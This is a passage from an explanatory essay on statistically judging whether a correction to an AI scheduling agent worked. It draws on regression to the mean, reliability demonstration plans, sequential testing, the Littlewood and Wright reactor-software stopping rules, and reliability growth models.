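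Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by more typical ones, which can make natural variation look like a real change.

The effect is well documented in road safety, because councils tend to put speed cameras where many crashes have recently happened. York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) includes an evaluation by statisticians at Newcastle University, who also summarize their earlier work. At 56 sites in the Northumbria police area, casualties fell by 32% after mobile cameras arrived, but the statisticians attributed a fall of 7% to the cameras and the rest to regression to the mean and a general downward trend. In an earlier study of 22 sites in North Yorkshire, casualties fell by 28%, and the statisticians attributed a 20% fall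 to the cameras.

The bias isn't always so large. At the 49 sites in the latest North Yorkshire evaluation, casualties fell by 130, from 339 to 209, and the statisticians attributed about 120 of that drop to the cameras. One likely reason is that they used five years of records from before each camera, while the earlier North Yorkshire study used at most two. A chance cluster of crashes makes less difference to a five-year total.

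### What would have happened anyway

Transport Scotland says an evaluation needs to compare the number of accidents after a treatment with the number that would have happened in the same period without it. Nobody can observe the second number, so evaluators have to estimate it.

The Newcastle statisticians did so with a method called empirical Bayes. They first predicted the casualties at each site from the records of similar sites without cameras, including the camera sites' own earlier years. They then took a weighted average of this prediction and the site's actual count, which pulled unusually high counts back towards the typical figure, and adjusted the result for the trend over time. On Cayton Low Road, for example, casualties fell from 27 in the five years before the camera to 16 in the five years after. They attributed 1.5 of this fall of 11 to regression to the mean, 0.8 to the trend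 and the remaining 8.7 to the camera. The estimate for the camera is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 18.9.

The manager could make a similar adjustment. Suppose other offices using the same agent find that it gets 2% of such bookings wrong. If the manager gives that figure and the office's own 5% equal weight, the baseline becomes 3.5%, and the chance of 60 clean bookings with a useless rule rises to 12%. (Equal weights are only for illustration. The right weights depend on how much the offices differ and how many bookings each has checked.)

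A longer baseline makes the estimate of the original error rate more precise and reduces the influence of one bad spell. If the manager had found 30 errors in the last 600 bookings, the error rate would still be 5%, but Fisher's test would give a p-value of 5.4% for the same clean run of 60. After deciding to add the rule, the manager could also wait a month before adding it, count the errors in that month, and use only that month as the baseline. This would remove the bias from choosing a bad spell, but about three more bookings would go wrong.

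Comparison groups account for regression to the mean more directly, because the untreated group regresses too. *Health Care Hotspotting*, a randomized trial led by the economist Amy Finkelstein, tested a programme in Camden for patients who used health care very heavily. The treated patients' admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they enrolled and the six months after, but admissions fell by a similar amount among patients randomly assigned to go without the programme. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the treated patients and 61.7% of the untreated patients had been readmitted. Finkelstein told MIT News that the treated group alone would have made the programme look like a huge success.

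*Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* (Clarke, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can happen. A care service invites an older person to join after a health crisis, and the person then recovers for reasons unrelated to the service. Where random assignment isn't possible, the paper suggests comparing the change in the treated group with the change in a similar untreated group. The manager could compare against another office that uses the agent without the rule, provided the two offices' error rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

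A comparison group is easier to find for an AI agent than for a road or a patient. The manager can give the same requests to a copy of the agent without the rule, show it the calendar as it stood at the time, and block it from sending the bookings. If the rule makes no difference, then when only one version gets a request wrong, it is equally likely to be either one. If there are five such requests, the chance that the version without the rule fails on all five by luck is 1/2^5, or about 3%.

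At an error rate of 5%, the copy without the rule would take about 100 requests to make five errors, so the latest 60 are probably too few. But the manager also has the 120 requests from before the rule and can run both versions again on all 180 without waiting for more. The bad spell that prompted the rule doesn't bias the result, because both versions get the same requests and the old errors don't count. If the copy without the rule also gets nearly all of them right, the original 5% was probably a bad spell, and the quiet month is no evidence that the rule works.

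## How should a trial be planned, and what if the mistake returns during it?

A trial requires deciding, before the first booking, how many bookings to check, what counts as a pass, and what to do if the mistake returns. The office manager's 60 clean bookings were not a trial because nobody had made these decisions. If the agent had got the 58th booking wrong, the manager could have called it a fluke and carried on, or rewritten the rule and started the count again.

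Engineers call this a reliability demonstration test. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes a plan as a pair of numbers, (n, c). Engineers test the product n times, and it passes if it fails at most c times. For the scheduling agent, n is the number of bookings across time zones, and c is the number of wrong bookings the manager will accept.

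### Passing a bad agent and failing a good one

A trial can pass a bad agent or fail a good one. Engineers call the first the consumer's risk, because the customer ends up with the bad product, and the second the producer's risk. A handbook chapter, SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, notes that removing both risks would take an infinitely long test, so someone has to decide how much of each to accept.

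To calculate the risks, the manager has to choose an error rate at which the agent should fail the trial and a lower one at which it should pass. Suppose the manager wants at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that still gets 5% of its bookings wrong, and wants to avoid failing one that now gets only 1% wrong.

The shortest plan is a run of 59 bookings with no errors, which an agent with a 5% error rate passes 4.8% of the time. But an agent with a 1% error rate fails this trial 45% of the time (1 − 0.99^59), and the manager would then probably rewrite a rule that was working well.

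Allowing one error makes the trial fairer but longer. The chance of passing is now the chance of no errors plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

With 93 bookings, the chance of passing is 5.0% for an agent with a 5% error rate and 76% for one with a 1% error rate. The 1% agent's chance of failing has dropped from 45% to 24%, but the trial takes 34 more bookings. The table adds plans that allow more errors, and plans for the office's own standard of one wrong booking in a hundred. Each plan has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent with the stated error rate.

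| Wrong bookings allowed | Trial against a 5% rate | Trial against a 1% rate | Chance of failing an agent with a fifth of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 4% |

At 60 bookings a month, the trials against a 5% rate take one to three months, and those against a 1% rate take five to 15 months. An office that can't wait 15 months can use the 299-booking plan, but it should expect to fail many agents that comfortably meet its standard. For example, an agent that gets only one booking in 500 wrong will fail nearly half the time.

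Nuclear engineers use the same numbers for a different purpose. They run a computer model of a reactor many times with varied inputs and look for a value, such as a temperature, that at least 95% of possible runs would stay below. They can use the highest result from 59 runs, because it is too low only if all 59 runs landed in the lower 95%, which has a probability of 0.95^59. They can also use the second-highest result from 93 runs. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that the 59-run method is safe but wasteful. In a test on a standard bell curve, it overshot the true value by 41% on average. The paper recommended using the fourth-highest result from 153 runs, which overshot by 21%.

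*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives similar plans for reinforcement-learning policies, which are programs that have learned by trial and error to control something such as a simulated robot. To show with 90% confidence that a policy fails in no more than 5% of episodes, a trial needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. The table continues to 306 episodes with ten failures and 2,275 with 100. A policy can pass the 2,275-episode trial with failures in 4.4% of episodes, but the 132-episode trial allows only 2.3%. A longer trial can pass agents that are closer to the limit because it measures their error rate more precisely.

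Dropping from 95% to 90% confidence shortens the no-error plan from 59 to 45 bookings. A guide from ASTM, a standards organization, lists 99%, 95%, 90% and 63.2% as commonly used confidence levels. The 63.2% level requires an error-free run as long as the average gap between failures, which is 20 bookings for the scheduling agent.

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad agent passes the trial. The chance that an agent which has passed is bad also depends on how common bad agents are. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allows for this by calculating its risks from a posterior distribution. Suppose half of all rules like the manager's do nothing, leaving the error rate at 5%, and the other half cut it to 1%. If the agent passes the 59-booking trial, the chance that its rule is useless is still 8%. If it passes the 181-booking trial, which allows up to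 four errors, the chance is 5%. The chance is lower because the longer trial passes far more of the good rules, while both trials pass useless ones about equally often.

### Checking the results every day

These plans assume that the manager decides only at the end of the trial. In practice, the results arrive daily, and the manager is tempted to stop as soon as they look good or to extend the trial when they don't.

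Checking results early does no harm if the agent fails for good at its first error, because it must still get all 59 bookings right to pass. But switching to a longer plan after an error raises the chance of passing a faulty agent. Suppose the agent makes one error in its first 59 bookings and the manager extends the trial to 93, then to 124 after a second error, and so on up to 181. Each plan on its own has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent with a 5% error rate, but that agent now has five chances to pass, which raises its overall chance to about 12%.

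GS and colleagues recommend something similar. To save effort, they suggest starting with a few episodes and collecting more only while the policy still looks likely to qualify. If an evaluator did this by moving down their table after each failure, allowing up to three failures, a policy that fails 5% of the time would pass about 20% of the time, although the table's stated confidence of 90% implies that it would pass no more than 10% of the time.

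Repeated checking causes the same problem in other kinds of test. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports simulations of 200 tosses of a fair coin, with an ordinary 5% test for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests wrongly found a bias in 16.5% of the simulations. A test designed for continuous checking wrongly found one in 3.1%.

Statisticians often explain such tests as a bet. Suppose the manager starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent still gets 5% of its bookings wrong. Each correct booking multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each wrong booking multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 1% error rate divided by its probability at a 5% error rate. If the error rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1. If the rate is higher, the manager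 loses money on average.

Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The manager can therefore check the balance every day and pass the agent as soon as the balance reaches $20. The chance of ever passing an agent with a 5% error rate is then no more than 5%, even if the trial has no fixed end.

Seventy-three correct bookings in a row turn $1 into $20, and each error cancels the gain from 39 correct bookings. The agent can pass after 73 bookings with no errors, 113 with one or 153 with two, compared with 59, 93 and 124 in the fixed plans. More bookings are needed because the trial can continue after an error. The scheduling agent's 60 clean bookings would have brought the balance to just under $12, so a manager who intended to continue after an error should wait for another 13. Under the office's 1% standard, with the bet placed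 on a true error rate of 0.2%, the agent needs 373 clean bookings, plus another 200 for each error.

The manager also needs a rule for when to end the trial and fail the agent. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test has a lower limit as well as an upper one. If the manager fails the agent when the balance drops to five cents, the agent fails after two errors in the first seven bookings or three in the first 47. An agent with a 1% error rate has less than a 5% chance of failing this way.

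On average, the test takes about 80 bookings to reach a decision if the error rate is 5%, and about 110 if it is 1%. The shortest fixed plan that keeps both risks below 5% takes 181 bookings. The test saves fewer bookings if the true rate is about 2.5%, because the gains and losses then nearly cancel and the balance can stay between the limits for a long time.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to agents after a change to their instructions, tools or model. With a fixed plan, detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj expected sequential testing to roughly halve the number of runs, and in experiments with five models it cut them by 78%. A test in *AgentAssay* can pass, fail or be inconclusive. The inconclusive result is useful for records like the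 manager's, since many people would otherwise read a month without errors as a pass.

The same methods can produce a running estimate instead of a decision. *SIEVE* (2025), a paper on the quality of code datasets, proposes publishing a card that lists the number of items checked, the number of violations found and an interval for the true violation rate. The interval stays valid however often people look at it and whenever they stop checking. An office could keep a similar card for each mistake it has corrected.

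A trial for time zone errors doesn't measure the risk of double-booked rooms or any other mistake the agent hasn't made yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the agent's next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Developers can check the bound after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a standard bound adjusted for repeated checking.

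### Does a Bayesian need to worry about stopping early?

Many Bayesian statisticians would say the manager can ignore all this. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so it doesn't matter why someone stopped collecting data. One error in 93 bookings gives the same posterior whether the manager planned to check 93 from the start or extended the trial after an error.

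This is consistent with the 12% figure, which is the chance of passing an agent whose error rate is exactly 5%. The posterior probability is an average over every rate that is plausible under the prior. A uniform prior gives no special weight to 5%, even though the rate will stay there if the rule does nothing. A manager who thinks the rule may well be useless should either include that possibility in the prior or use a test, such as the bet, that limits the chance of passing an agent whose rate is still 5%.

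*Knowing When to Stop* also requires that the test cases come in random order and that the model not change during the test. Suppose the manager tests the agent on saved requests sorted by city, with the easy ones first. If the manager stops after a long run without mistakes, the agent may never have been tested on the hard cases.

### Why starting again is unsafe

If the mistake returns during a trial, the natural response is to change the rule and start again from zero. This is less strict than it seems, because the manager discards the error along with the correct bookings that came before it.

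Suppose the pass rule is 59 clean bookings in a row, with a fresh start after every error, and none of the manager's changes has any effect. The agent still gets 5% of its bookings wrong, so each attempt has a 4.8% chance of success. It will need 20.6 attempts on average. All but the last end in an error, which makes 19.6 errors, and at one error per 20 bookings that takes

19.6 / 0.05 = 392 bookings

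On average, the agent takes about six and a half months to pass and puts about 20 meetings at the wrong hour in that time. The formula for the average number of exposures is ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p. For an agent with a 10% error rate, it gives about 5,000 bookings, or seven years. Any agent that sometimes gets a booking right will eventually pass.

The fault is easy to miss because each attempt looks like a proper trial. After a pass, the manager can truthfully report that the latest version of the rule went 59 bookings without an error, which an agent with a 5% error rate would do less than 5% of the time, but the report leaves out the failed attempts.

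### The reactor that had to pass 4,602 tests

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how this problem came up in the 1990s, during the assessment of software that ran a nuclear reactor's main protection system. The software had to shut the reactor down safely whenever sensor readings showed that it was needed. Engineers call each such occasion a demand.

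The design allowed the system to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. This requirement was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler backup system without software. The regulator based its licensing decision on other arguments, but the utility company volunteered to demonstrate the failure rate by testing. It had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and everyone agreed that they could tell whether the system had responded correctly.

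The plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the classical calculation gives 4,603. If the system failed on any demand, the engineers would have to find and remove the fault, since the regulator would not accept a reactor running software with a known fault. The repaired system would then have to pass another test, and the question was how long it should be.

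Littlewood and Wright showed that treating a repaired system as completely new and repeating the original test could be too lenient. Supporters of this proposal thought it was cautious because it gave no credit for demands the system had handled correctly before the failure. But it also leaves out the failure itself. A failure early in the test is evidence that the software is less reliable than expected, and possibly that the people who wrote it are less capable or the problem is harder.

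They proposed keeping all the evidence. After j failures in N demands, a uniform prior gives a posterior density proportional to

p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j)

The probability that the failure rate is below a given limit depends on the number of failures and the total number of demands, but not on when the failures occurred. Littlewood and Wright calculated that a 99% probability of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one failure, or 8,402 with two.

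After a failure, the engineers subtract the demands already run from the new total, and the system must handle the rest without failing. If the first failure comes at demand 1,000, the system must handle another 5,635 demands, about a thousand more than in the original test. If it comes at the first demand, 6,634 remain. If it comes at demand 4,602, just before the system would have passed, only 2,033 remain. If it comes at demand 2,033, the second test is as long as the first.

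The manager can use the totals in the earlier table in the same way. Suppose the agent is on the 299-booking trial and gets booking 61 wrong. The total rises to 473, so another 412 clean bookings must follow. If the error had come at booking 250, the agent would need another 223. An error at booking 174 would leave 299 to go, the same as starting again. Extending the trial after each error carries the extra risk of passing a bad agent described above, but it is much safer than starting again. Under the corresponding rule for a 5% rate, an agent with a 10% error rate would almost never pass, whereas it would be certain to pass in the end if the trial restarted after each error.

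Littlewood and Wright note that the reactor engineers found it convenient to run all the demands of one type together, such as those caused by broken pipes, before moving on to the next type. This meant they could not stop at the first failure, because its position in the sequence was not meaningful. They had to run all 4,602 demands, count the failures and look up the new total required. One failure would require another 2,033 demands, and a second failure among those would require 1,767 more. Someone who replays saved requests to an agent in groups should also finish the whole set before counting failures.

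### Asking for a clean future

Littlewood and Wright were dissatisfied with this rule because a late failure could still make the next test shorter than the one the system had just failed. They also doubted that a bound on the failure rate was the right target. A 99% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% probability that it is higher, perhaps much higher, but people tend to forget this and treat 1 in 1,000 as the actual rate. The operators of a reactor want to know how likely the system is to get through the coming demands without failing.

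They therefore tried a second target, a stated probability that the system will handle the next m demands without a failure. To make the two rules comparable, they chose targets that a system would also meet after 4,602 demands without a failure. The prediction formula for clean runs gives such a system a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly, a 90% chance for the next 500 and an 82% chance for the next 1,000.

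The two rules require different totals once a failure occurs. With the 46-demand target, one failure raises the total to 9,229 demands under the second rule, compared with 6,635 under the first. Two failures raise the second rule's total to 13,855. Even if the first failure comes at demand 4,602, the system must handle another 4,627 without failing. Under the second rule, each new test is longer than the one before, whenever the failure occurs.

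The reason is visible in the formula. With a uniform prior and j failures in N demands, the chance that the next m are clean is approximately

(N / (N + m))^(j+1)

With no failures, the fraction must reach 99%. With one failure, its square must reach 99%, so the fraction must be about 99.5%, which takes about twice as many demands. Each further failure adds roughly the length of the original test. This is because a failure makes high error rates much more plausible, and a system with a high error rate is very unlikely to complete a long run of demands without failing.

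Suppose the office manager wants a 90% chance that all 60 of next month's bookings will be correct. That takes 539 clean bookings, or nine months. If the agent makes one error during the trial, the total rises to 1,109, or more than 18 months. This rule is probably too strict for an office calendar, where a wrong booking is an annoyance, but Littlewood and Wright think it is better for systems whose failures can kill people.

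### Does the repair earn any credit?

Both rules treat the repaired system as if it were no better than before. One could object that this is too pessimistic, because the engineers have found and removed a fault, so the system should now fail less often.

Littlewood and Wright agree that the assumption is pessimistic, and they defend it. Nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the failure rate. They cite earlier work on software products showing that some faults cause failures thousands of times less often than others, so the one that happened to appear may have been a very small part of the problem. Even a perfect repair might then leave the failure rate almost unchanged. Without evidence of how large the improvement was, they think the only safe assumption for a reactor is that there was none. (Reliability growth models do give credit for repairs, at the price of further assumptions.)

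The same argument applies to the scheduling agent. If it puts a Kathmandu call at the wrong hour and the manager adds a line about Kathmandu, that line may stop the error for good. But few of the office's bookings involve Kathmandu, and the agent would still have trouble with daylight saving time or subtraction. The manager has a stronger case for credit if the change covers every booking, such as a check that recomputes each attendee's local time.

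A repair can also fail, and a single rerun may not reveal this, because a language model may get the request right by luck. If the agent still gets the request wrong 30% of the time, one rerun will look fine 70% of the time, and the manager would need nine reruns to bring the chance that all of them look fine below 5%. Littlewood and Wright consider a failed repair unlikely to go unnoticed, because engineers rerun old test cases after every change and would see the same failure again, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary software.

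The worst case is a repair that introduces a new fault. Fear of this was the original reason for treating the repaired reactor software as new. The fear was sound, but repeating the same test was the wrong remedy. Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules do not allow for such a repair. Their calculations assume a constant failure rate, while a bad repair could raise it by any amount. They thought the repair process would be hard to model and left that for later. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues study the related problem of how much the record of an old system can tell us about a replacement believed to be better.

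Adding an instruction to fix an agent's mistake may make the agent worse. The manager is tempted to add one each time the mistake returns, but Anthropic warns that agents may follow instructions less closely when the instruction file is long, and that applies to the old instructions as well as the new one. A rule added for Kathmandu could make the agent less likely to check London. If the manager suspects that a change has made things worse, the clean bookings from before the change are no longer good evidence about the agent, and the shorter trial that a late error allows is not safe. The manager should then stop counting those bookings but still count the error. For the 1% standard, this means another 473 bookings with no new error, because the one error the trial allows has already happened.

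## What do reliability growth models add?

Littlewood and Wright gave a repaired system no credit for its repair, because nobody knew how much the repair had helped. Reliability growth models estimate how much it helped from the results of earlier repairs. Engineers record every failure throughout testing and repair, then fit a curve that shows how fast the failure rate is falling. The curve covers failures of every kind, so the office manager would have to log double-booked rooms and missing attendees as well as meetings at the wrong hour.

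### Duane's straight line

In 1964, J. T. Duane published an observation about aircraft equipment in development. Duane divided the number of failures so far by the testing time so far, and plotted this average rate against the testing time with both scales logarithmic. The points lay roughly on a straight line that sloped down:

log C(t) = δ − α log t

Here C(t) is the average failure rate up to time t, α measures how steeply the line falls, and δ sets its height. A straight line on log scales means that each doubling of testing time cuts the average rate by the same fraction. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that early corrections help most because the most frequent types of failure tend to appear first.

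In later military data, α varied between systems, although Duane had thought it could be 0.5 for all of them. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons developers, gives an average of 0.34 and a range of 0.23 to 0.53 for equipment whose use is measured in time or distance.

Larry Crow, of the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned the line into a probability model in 1974. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures in the first t tasks is

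N(t) = a t^b

where b is 1 − α, and the actual number varies at random around this expectation. If b is below 1, the system is improving. If it is 1, the failure rate is steady, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, which works out as b × N(t)/t, or b times the average rate so far.

Suppose the scheduling agent fails 40 times in its first 1,000 tasks of all kinds and 20 times in the next 1,000, while the office keeps correcting it. Doubling the number of tasks has multiplied total failures by 60/40 = 1.5, so 2^b = 1.5 and b is about 0.585. The average failure rate is 60/2,000, or 3% per task, and the current rate is 0.585 × 3%, or about 1.8% per task. The average is higher because it includes the failures from before most of the corrections.

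The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the failure rate had been steady, there would be only a 0.7% chance of 20 or fewer of the 60 failures falling in the second half. The current rate is much less certain. Estimated from only two counts, it has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 3%.

A plot like Duane's can also show an improvement that isn't there. Hall (2008), in *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*, describes a 1992 simulation study by Ellis in which Duane's method showed growth even when failures were generated at a constant rate. One likely reason is that people plot a point each time the system fails, which tends to make the earliest points too high. Ellis found Crow's version better for telling whether the rate was changing.

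### Why some repairs matter more than others

Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published a model for software in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with a certain number of faults, that every fault causes failures at the same rate, and that programmers remove each fault completely when it first causes a failure. Under these assumptions, the failure rate falls by the same amount with every repair until it reaches zero.

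Suppose ten faults together cause the scheduling agent's 5% error rate. If all ten caused errors equally often, each repair would remove half a percentage point. But if one fault causes errors in 3.2% of bookings and the other nine in 0.2% each, the large fault will probably appear first, and repairing it will cut the error rate to 1.8%. Each later repair will then remove only 0.2 points, so a manager who expects equal steps will wrongly think that one more repair will finish the job. At 60 bookings a month, it would take about two years, on average, for all nine smaller faults to appear.

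Real faults differ greatly in how often they cause problems. Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software in service found that most of the benefit of removing defects in advance came from a small number that caused frequent problems and came to light early. Adams also allowed for repairs that introduce new faults, a possibility the Jelinski-Moranda model leaves out. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) describes Adams's study as one of the few fault studies with data on how much people used the software. IBM had the data because it charged customers by machine usage.

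Later models drop the assumption of equal faults. The Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) reports that researchers have been looking for a general model of software failures since the early 1970s. A 1987 textbook discussed 18 candidates, but researchers still haven't found one that is good enough.

Software reliability models also make an assumption that doesn't hold for language models. The National Research Council notes that ordinary code either handles a given operation correctly every time or fails every time, so the randomness comes from which operations people use. An agent can get the same request right once and wrong the next time. A correction may therefore make a failure rarer without eliminating it, which is how engineers usually think about hardware repairs.

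### Adding up the failures that remain

Projection models allow for partial repairs. Engineers use them when they have made a batch of corrections and want to estimate the new failure rate before testing again. Each type of failure has its own rate, λ, and a correction removes a fraction of it, d, called the fix effectiveness. The part that remains is (1 − d) × λ. The projected failure rate is

the sum of (1 − d) × λ over all the types seen so far + the combined rate of the types not yet seen

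(For a type that nobody tries to correct, d is zero.)

The last term is hard to estimate because these types haven't caused any failures yet. Engineers infer it from how often the known types repeat. The larger the share of failures that are of familiar types, the fewer types are probably left to find.

Suppose the office instead leaves the agent unchanged for its first 1,000 tasks, sorts the 40 failures into 15 types, and then corrects all 15 at once. One of the handbook's methods estimates the share of the failure rate due to types not yet seen as 1/(1 + x), where x solves ln(1 + x)/x = 15/40. Here x is about 4.6, so the share is 18%. Unseen types therefore account for about 0.7 percentage points of the 4% failure rate per task, and known types account for the other 3.3. If the corrections remove 70% of the known part, 1.0 point of it remains, and the projected failure rate is 1.7% per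 task.

Taking 30% of 4% gives 1.2%, but this leaves out the types of failure not yet seen. The National Research Council warns that ignoring them makes estimates too optimistic. However well the 15 corrections work, they may not help at all with a sixteenth type of failure.

### Where the 70% comes from

Engineers commonly plan on an average fix effectiveness of 70%. *Reliability Growth Planning*, a guide from ReliaSoft, which sells reliability software, attributes the figure only to "a study". The Department of Defense's handbook reports a mean of 0.70, a median of 0.71 and a range of 0.55 to 0.85, and attributes them to a data study that Paul Ellner and Bruce Trapnell wrote for AMSAA in 1990.

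These numbers describe averages for whole systems. A system average of 55% can include some corrections that worked perfectly and others that did nothing, so single corrections probably vary much more than the range suggests. A footnote in the handbook adds that software fixes may be more effective. That is plausible for ordinary code, where a programmer can often remove a fault completely, but a written rule leaves a language model's old tendency in place. Nobody in 1990 was measuring rules for language models, so the 70% is at best a rough guide to them. (Experiments on corrected agents give more direct evidence.)

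The fix effectiveness used in a projection is often someone's opinion. The handbook lists this as a limitation of its methods, and the National Research Council says it limits how much anyone should trust a projection that shows a system meeting its requirement.

It is possible to estimate the average from data. Hall describes a method that Gibson and Crow published in 1989, which runs the projection backwards. Engineers test the corrected system again, measure its failure rate, and solve for the fix effectiveness that would have predicted it. If the agent in the example failed 20 times in the 1,000 tasks after its 15 corrections, the new rate would be 2%, and

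2.0 = 0.7 + (1 − d) × 3.3

gives a fix effectiveness of about 61%. But an agent that fails 20 times could easily have failed 13 times or 30. Allowing for this, the average fix effectiveness could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The data are too thin to tell good corrections from mediocre ones even when we pool 15 of them.

### What the trend says about one correction

If the manager's time zone rule has the average effectiveness of 70%, it cuts the agent's error rate from 5% to 1.5%. This is still above the office's standard of 1%, which would take an effectiveness of 80% to meet. At that rate of 1.5%, the agent would still have a 40% chance of getting 60 bookings right in a row. The chance would be 26% at an effectiveness of 55%, and 64% at 85%.

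The manager can't use a growth curve to tell which of these cases applies. Suppose we fit the Crow-AMSAA model to the time zone errors alone. The total was six after 120 bookings and still six after 180, so b is zero and so is the estimated current error rate. That estimate adds nothing to the fact that nobody saw an error in the last 60 bookings. The handbook limits the method to complex systems with many possible failures and many opportunities to correct them, but here there is only one mistake and one correction.

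Even a curve based on many failures shows only that the office's corrections help on the whole, not whether a particular one worked. If the office makes 15 corrections and the failure rate halves, five of the corrections may have had no effect, and the time zone rule could be one of those five.

That knowledge is still a useful starting point for judging the next correction. Suppose the manager's experience suggests that the new rule is equally likely to be 55%, 70% or 85% effective. The expected error rate is then 1.5% before any bookings and, by Bayes' theorem, 1.3% after 60 clean ones. Most of the confidence that the rate is this low comes from the earlier corrections, and very little from the 60 clean bookings, so that confidence depends on whether the new rule resembles the earlier corrections.

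Some engineers give a correction more credit than this. Once a system has gone through further testing without repeating a failure, they delete part of that failure from the record, a practice called failure discounting. Hall describes a 1990 study in which Woods tested the practice on four growth models and found that it led to overoptimistic estimates, especially in models that use the whole cumulative record. The manager would be doing the same thing by deleting some of the six wrong bookings from the log after a clean month. The manager would then be counting the clean month twice, once as 60 correct bookings and again as a reason to delete wrong ones, even though it may have been luck.

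### The National Research Council's criticisms

A National Research Council panel reviewed how the US military uses growth models. Its main concerns about their validity were that testing time is often a poor predictor of reliability and that the models generally ignore test conditions. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix the failures they find, and then test it in the heat, the failure rate may rise even though the system has fewer faults than before. Similarly, if an agent's first 1,000 tasks are hard and its next 1,000 are easy, its failure rate will fall even if nobody corrects it.

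The panel also objected that the Crow-AMSAA curve falls smoothly throughout a test, even while nobody is changing the system, whereas real improvements arrive in steps when engineers install fixes. If the office had made all its corrections at task 1,000, the natural estimate of the current failure rate would be 2% per task, based on the 20 failures since then. The curve's figure of 1.8% would include an improvement nobody had made. If a growth curve fits badly because of when engineers made their fixes or how well the fixes worked, CSIAC (2013), a Defense Department information centre, advises against using it to assess the latest version or to extrapolate.

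The panel accepted growth models for planning a test programme and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking its progress. But it suspected that in many cases they just fitted a curve and did no better than ordinary regression. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation, and it expected that such validation would usually show that they cannot predict beyond the very near future. Hall cites an earlier paper, from 1998, in which Seglie, then chief scientific adviser to the Pentagon's director of operational testing, wrote that growth models had a poor record of predicting reliability in the field.

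The scheduling agent shows how a forecast can go wrong. Extended forward, its curve reaches a failure rate of 1% per task after about 7,750 tasks. But the curve has no floor, so it will reach any rate eventually. The handbook recommends checking such a forecast against the "growth potential", the best result the programme could achieve if it found every type of failure it was willing to fix. If the office is willing to correct types that make up 95% of an initial 4% failure rate, and each correction removes 70%, the lowest rate it can reach is

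4% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) = 1.3%

Under these assumptions, the agent will never reach 1%. The office would have to make its corrections more effective, perhaps by replacing written rules with software checks.

### Does the theory apply to agents at all?

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not directly apply to AI agents. People may disagree about what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. There is no fixed distribution of demands over which to average a failure rate, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. Operating conditions also drift as the surrounding software, data and users change.

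Rabanser and colleagues want to measure how agents behave now while they work out the formal definitions, and they do not conclude that engineers should abandon failure rates. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident in the established methods. They extend reliability growth to AI by treating retraining or a change of policy as a repair, and by measuring exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls. They add that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, the conditions it covers and the evidence for it. The evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change.

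The objection is much weaker for one well-defined mistake than for an agent's overall failure rate. The manager has defined a wrong booking, counts only bookings across time zones, and can check each one against the attendees' local times. The mix of cities may still change, but that would affect any record, with or without a fitted curve. A curve for all the agent's failures has a bigger problem, because a call with Kathmandu and a room for two people down the hall each count as one unit of exposure. The curve will move if the office starts giving the agent more of one and less of the other. Military engineers have the same difficulty when they test a vehicle on roads one month and in mud the next, but they at least have a written profile of its expected use.

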